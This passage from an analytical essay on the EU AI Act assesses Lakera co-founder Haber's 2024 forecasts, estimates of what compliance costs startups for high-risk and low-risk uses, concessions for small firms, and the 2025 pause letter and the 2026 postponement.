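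The case for testing doesn't depend on this commercial interest. The European Parliament had voted months earlier for extensive testing of foundation models, and European standards drafters and the British government later called for adversarial or security testing of applications. A shop can do much of this testing with its own staff and OWASP's free list. Agreement among standards bodies would help any developer, whether or not it buys a security product. The advice to start from a threat model may even reduce demand for such products, because a chatbot that can't issue refunds doesn't need a tool to block fraudulent ones.

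The case for automated defences depends much more on trusting the seller. Large applications receive too many messages for people to check, so some automation is necessary. But the plan contains no figures on how many attacks these defences stop or how many legitimate requests they block. No automated filter catches every attack, and the plan mentions open questions about "the theoretical limits of guardrails". A buyer would need independent tests on its own application before relying on these tools, and a regulator would need much broader evidence before making them compulsory.

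## The January 2024 Fortune article and whether startups can comply

In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, Haber (2024) told businesses what to expect from the Act, less than four weeks after negotiators reached political agreement on it. He begins by saying that the US executive order on AI and the UK's safety summit had ended the EU's long lead in regulating technology, and that the EU was now taking the lead back with a law "bolder and more comprehensive than any of its global counterparts". That comparison has held up, partly because President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

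### A law designed for narrow AI

Haber says, correctly, that the Act's drafters had narrow, predictive systems in mind, such as software that helps to diagnose patients or assess borrowers. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) points out that neither the Commission's 2021 draft nor its impact assessment considered general-purpose AI. Haber also says the Act had been under way for more than four years before language models became popular in late 2022. That is true only if one counts the preparatory work, since the Commission published its proposal nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared.

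Haber says generative AI then nearly undid the law and left it "over a cliff hanging on by a thread". He relies on private conversations in Brussels, which outsiders can't check, and the image is overdone. But France, Germany and Italy did oppose binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. The institutions had to agree on the whole law, so a deadlock over models could have held up everything else.

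Haber calls the resulting rules for generative AI a "comparatively small addendum to the original framework". This is fair in terms of length, as the chapter on general-purpose models takes up six of the original Act's 113 articles. But providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, while the high-risk duties at the centre of the 2021 design still don't apply.

### The missing technical detail

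Haber's best prediction was that the technical details, which were still undecided, would determine what the law meant for companies. They did, mostly because they were late. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out only weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission then missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. Companies' lawyers responded by reading the law very cautiously, which held up development, according to TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August*, which collects the views of founders and advisers. The guidelines were still in draft in July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The harmonised standards were also delayed, seriously enough that the EU changed the law.

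Haber also expected the next phase to bring industry-specific controls for generative AI, but there is less sign of those. The code of practice covers models regardless of which industry uses them, and the aviation regulator, which has gone further than most regulators with machine learning, has so far left language models out of its guidance.

### The enforcement forecast

Haber wrote that, "whether we like it or not", the Act would "be enforced within the next 12-24 months", or between January 2025 and January 2026. Two sets of rules did start in that period, the first bans in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission could not fine the providers of those models until August 2026.

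The forecast was wrong about the high-risk duties. Even under the original timetable, they would have started at least 31 months after the article. The 2026 amendment moved the start to 47 months after the article for the listed uses and 55 months for regulated products. A reader who applied the forecast to the whole Act would have prepared for its most expensive part about two years too soon.

In the Fortune article, Haber told companies of all sizes to "move quickly" on compliance, though he also said the details were unsettled. Lakera's guide to the Act also quotes him advising businesses to review all their AI work, "from data quality and model robustness to security". Some of this was sensible at any date. A company can list its AI systems, work out their risk class and test their security without waiting for a standard, and doing so may save it an expensive redesign. Building a full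 compliance system in 2024 was much riskier, because nobody could yet say what would satisfy the authorities.

### What Haber has said about startups

Haber has said little about startups, mostly in passing. In the 2021 essay he wrote that the most important goal was to let startups and application developers innovate, so that Europe didn't lose ground to "less-regulated areas, such as China and the US". He added that rules "done right" could even give Europe "a regulatory edge". The 2023 plan he co-signed called for companies of all sizes to be able to test and audit their applications "with minimal overhead". The *Fortune* article added the call to prepare.

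Together these statements imply that startups can comply if officials write concrete guidance, testing becomes cheap, and companies start early, though Haber never says so directly. He gives no estimate of what compliance costs, and the plan doesn't explain what counts as minimal overhead or who should pay for it.

In his interviews, Haber says almost nothing about whether startups can comply. In Pulse 2.0's *Lakera*, from about the time of the plan, he calls himself an adviser on the AI Act but doesn't discuss what it requires of startups. He told SiliconANGLE (2024) that security tools "can't get in the way of user experience", which is a requirement for products rather than laws. In Citi Ventures' interview *Securing Gen AI* (2025), he talks about agents and data leaks, and mentions regulation only to say that Lakera had thought about how AI systems could satisfy the strictest rules. The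 topics listed for Swisspreneur's podcast *Why Fortune 500 Companies Are Partnering Up with Lakera AI* (2025) don't include the Act.

Haber doesn't explain how a regulatory edge would work either. Business customers might ask suppliers for proof of compliance, which would help startups that have it win contracts. TechRound's contributors report that large buyers already demand such proof. But customers may assume that big suppliers are the safer choice. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports this view from companies in 15 interviews, held in autumn 2025 for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. If those companies are right, the edge would go to large suppliers such as Microsoft and Adobe.

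### Estimates of the cost

The best-known figures come from appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI. In October and November 2022, it surveyed 113 startups and other AI developers in six EU countries, with help from national AI associations, and separately surveyed 15 venture capital firms. Between 33% and 50% of the companies expected their main product to be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be.

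Only 63 companies estimated their costs. About half of them gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000, the range in the Commission's impact assessment, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. A French startup with four people said it could not estimate the cost. About half of the companies surveyed thought the Act would slow their AI development.

The survey's summary puts the share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI at 16%, but the main text puts it at about 12% and gives 16% as the share that expected to benefit from the Act. The two numbers may have been mixed up.

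These answers are weak evidence of what the final law costs. The associations that distributed the survey were campaigning for lighter rules, a third of the startups hadn't looked at the Act before, and all the respondents were judging a draft. Lawmakers later added exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The survey is better evidence of what startups wanted, which was mostly practical guidance, case studies and expert advice. Haber had asked for much the same a year earlier.

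*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, relies less on companies' own opinions. It collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and experts then reviewed the results. Of the 559 startups that could be classified, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk.

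The Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% doesn't hold for German AI startups. But the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, whereas the Institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. A quarter of startups can be high-risk even if far fewer than a quarter of their uses are.

For costs, the Institute cites a 2021 study for the Commission, which estimated €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product at a company with 50 employees. In TechRound, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck estimates €200,000 to €500,000 at the start and €80,000 to €150,000 a year after that. All of these figures are forecasts, because no company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties.

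Hogue-Spears also claims that a small team using a lab's model through its API is only a deployer, with costs under €50,000, until it retrains the model on its own data. Startups should be careful with this claim, because the maker of the CV-sorting tool is a provider whether or not it has retrained a model.

### A hiring tool and a marketing tool

If the startup with the hiring tool has raised €2 million, compliance for this one product would use up 11% to 16% of that money at the 2021 estimate. The sum is realistic, since the Institute's median funding figures for the three risk classes lie between €1.4 million and €2.4 million. If the startup spends €100,000 a month, the money spent on compliance would have given it two to three more months to look for customers.

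Lakera raised $10 million in October 2023, about €9.4 million according to Silicon Canals' *Swiss Lakera AI bags €9.4M*. The same bill would have been only 2% to 3% of that. Lakera probably wouldn't have had to pay it, because filtering prompts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The estimate may not fit a startup of ten people, which has less to document than a company of fifty but nobody whose job is to document it. Julia Hoxha, who runs the startup Zana Technologies, told Hacker and colleagues that a startup needs someone in charge of regulation as well as a head of technology from the beginning, especially if its product is high-risk.

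Multiply, a startup that makes AI tools for marketing teams, is in a very different position. Its co-founder Magnus Wretblad told TechRound that the company doesn't make decisions about credit or healthcare. Its main duties likely concern transparency, such as marking generated content. Wretblad still complains that legal work and documentation slow the company down, but gives no figure. Even a cost of €50,000 would be 2.5% of a €2 million budget. By the Institute's numbers, about three-quarters of German AI startups are closer to Multiply's position than to the hiring startup's.

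Lightly regulated companies can also face costs that the Act doesn't impose. Tiplu, a German company, sells a tool that helps to write medical letters and isn't a medical device. Its head of compliance told Hacker and colleagues that buyers now use tenders to ask suppliers to promise that a product meets all legal requirements that may apply, now and in future. A small supplier has to pay a lawyer to interpret that clause or sign it without being sure it can comply.

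### Relief for small companies

The Act lets small companies use a simpler form of technical documentation and a quality management system that fits their size. Orrick considers the quality management system one of the more expensive duties. Small companies also pay lower fees for outside assessments, which helps a maker of medical AI more than the hiring startup, because the startup can assess its own product. Maria Mohonea, a lawyer at Barnes Law, told TechRound that these concessions reduce fees but not the underlying work.

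Small companies also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop or test products under a regulator's supervision. The original Act required every member state to have at least one by August 2026. Sandboxes are the part of the Act closest to Haber's wish that regulators and startups work through real cases together. Some startups in the 2022 survey were sceptical. One said its product needed paying customers, who "exist in the real world and not in sandboxes". Another worried about having to reveal how it had solved technical problems.

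The largest concession on paper concerns fines. A small company's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a larger company's is the higher of the two. If the hiring startup has €2 million in annual turnover, it can be fined at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, rather than €15 million.

A fine of €60,000 is far less than any of the estimates for complying, so a startup that looked only at the fine would risk not complying. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which would probably do more damage, but this threat works only if they are able to enforce it. Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that others were putting off compliance until the authorities were ready. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion said that "the ones who play by the rules are the ones who lose out".

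The 2026 amendment gave the hiring startup sixteen more months. The extra time helps if the standards arrive before December 2027, since the startup can then build its system once instead of guessing and rebuilding. The amendment also rewarded the companies that had waited. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the amendment was not a general pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

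### The 2025 letter for a pause

A year before the amendment, founders and investors had asked for more than it gave them. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, wrote an open letter in June 2025 and gathered close to 30 supporters. They included Anton Osika of the coding startup Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia and the investor Harry Stebbings. The letter called for a "well-calibrated pause" and a workable plan in place of "a rushed ticking time bomb".

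They pointed out that the code of practice was still unfinished weeks before the rules for general-purpose models were due to start. Synthesia's head of policy argued that without common guidance, each country would interpret the Act differently and startups would bear the cost of the differences. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, said that big companies could afford lawyers while startups might move away or lose investors. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act at the Commission, similarly warns in Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that compliance costs could be prohibitive for small AI companies.

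The argument about timing was strong, and the EU accepted a version of it when it postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late. The claim that startups would leave is weaker, because it is based on what founders say they might do, and a company that moves to London still has to comply if it wants European customers.

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) published the best answer to the letter six weeks before it appeared. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, they argue that ordinary bureaucracy is what holds European startups back. A founder in Estonia can register a company online in ten minutes for about €200, while in Belgium registration costs more than €1,000 in notary fees and can take weeks. They add that the EU's capital markets are fragmented and its bankruptcy laws harsh. The safety rules for the most capable models, by contrast, affect about ten companies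 worldwide, all of which can afford to comply. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, but Sten Tamkivi invests in startups and would gain if they had fewer rules to follow.

Uuk and Tamkivi's argument is convincing about the models it covers, but it doesn't help the hiring startup, because they don't discuss the high-risk duties that create its costs. Cheaper company registration would save the startup perhaps €1,000, while compliance would cost it more than €200,000. The letter's supporters treated the Act as the same burden for every startup, although half of German AI startups are low-risk and have almost no duties under it.

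Civil society groups had a separate objection to any pause. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that authorities would be lenient at first anyway because they lacked staff, and that a formal pause would only stop them from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations. This is a good argument against suspending the bans, but it is weaker for the high-risk duties, where a company acting in good faith had no finished standard to follow.

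Haber agreed with each camp on some points. Like the letter's supporters, he worried about losing ground to the US and China and wanted guidance that a small company could use. He agreed with Uuk and Tamkivi that good safety rules and innovation could go together, and he too pointed to aviation and medicine. Sifted doesn't name him among the signers, and he has no known position on the pause or the 2026 postponement.
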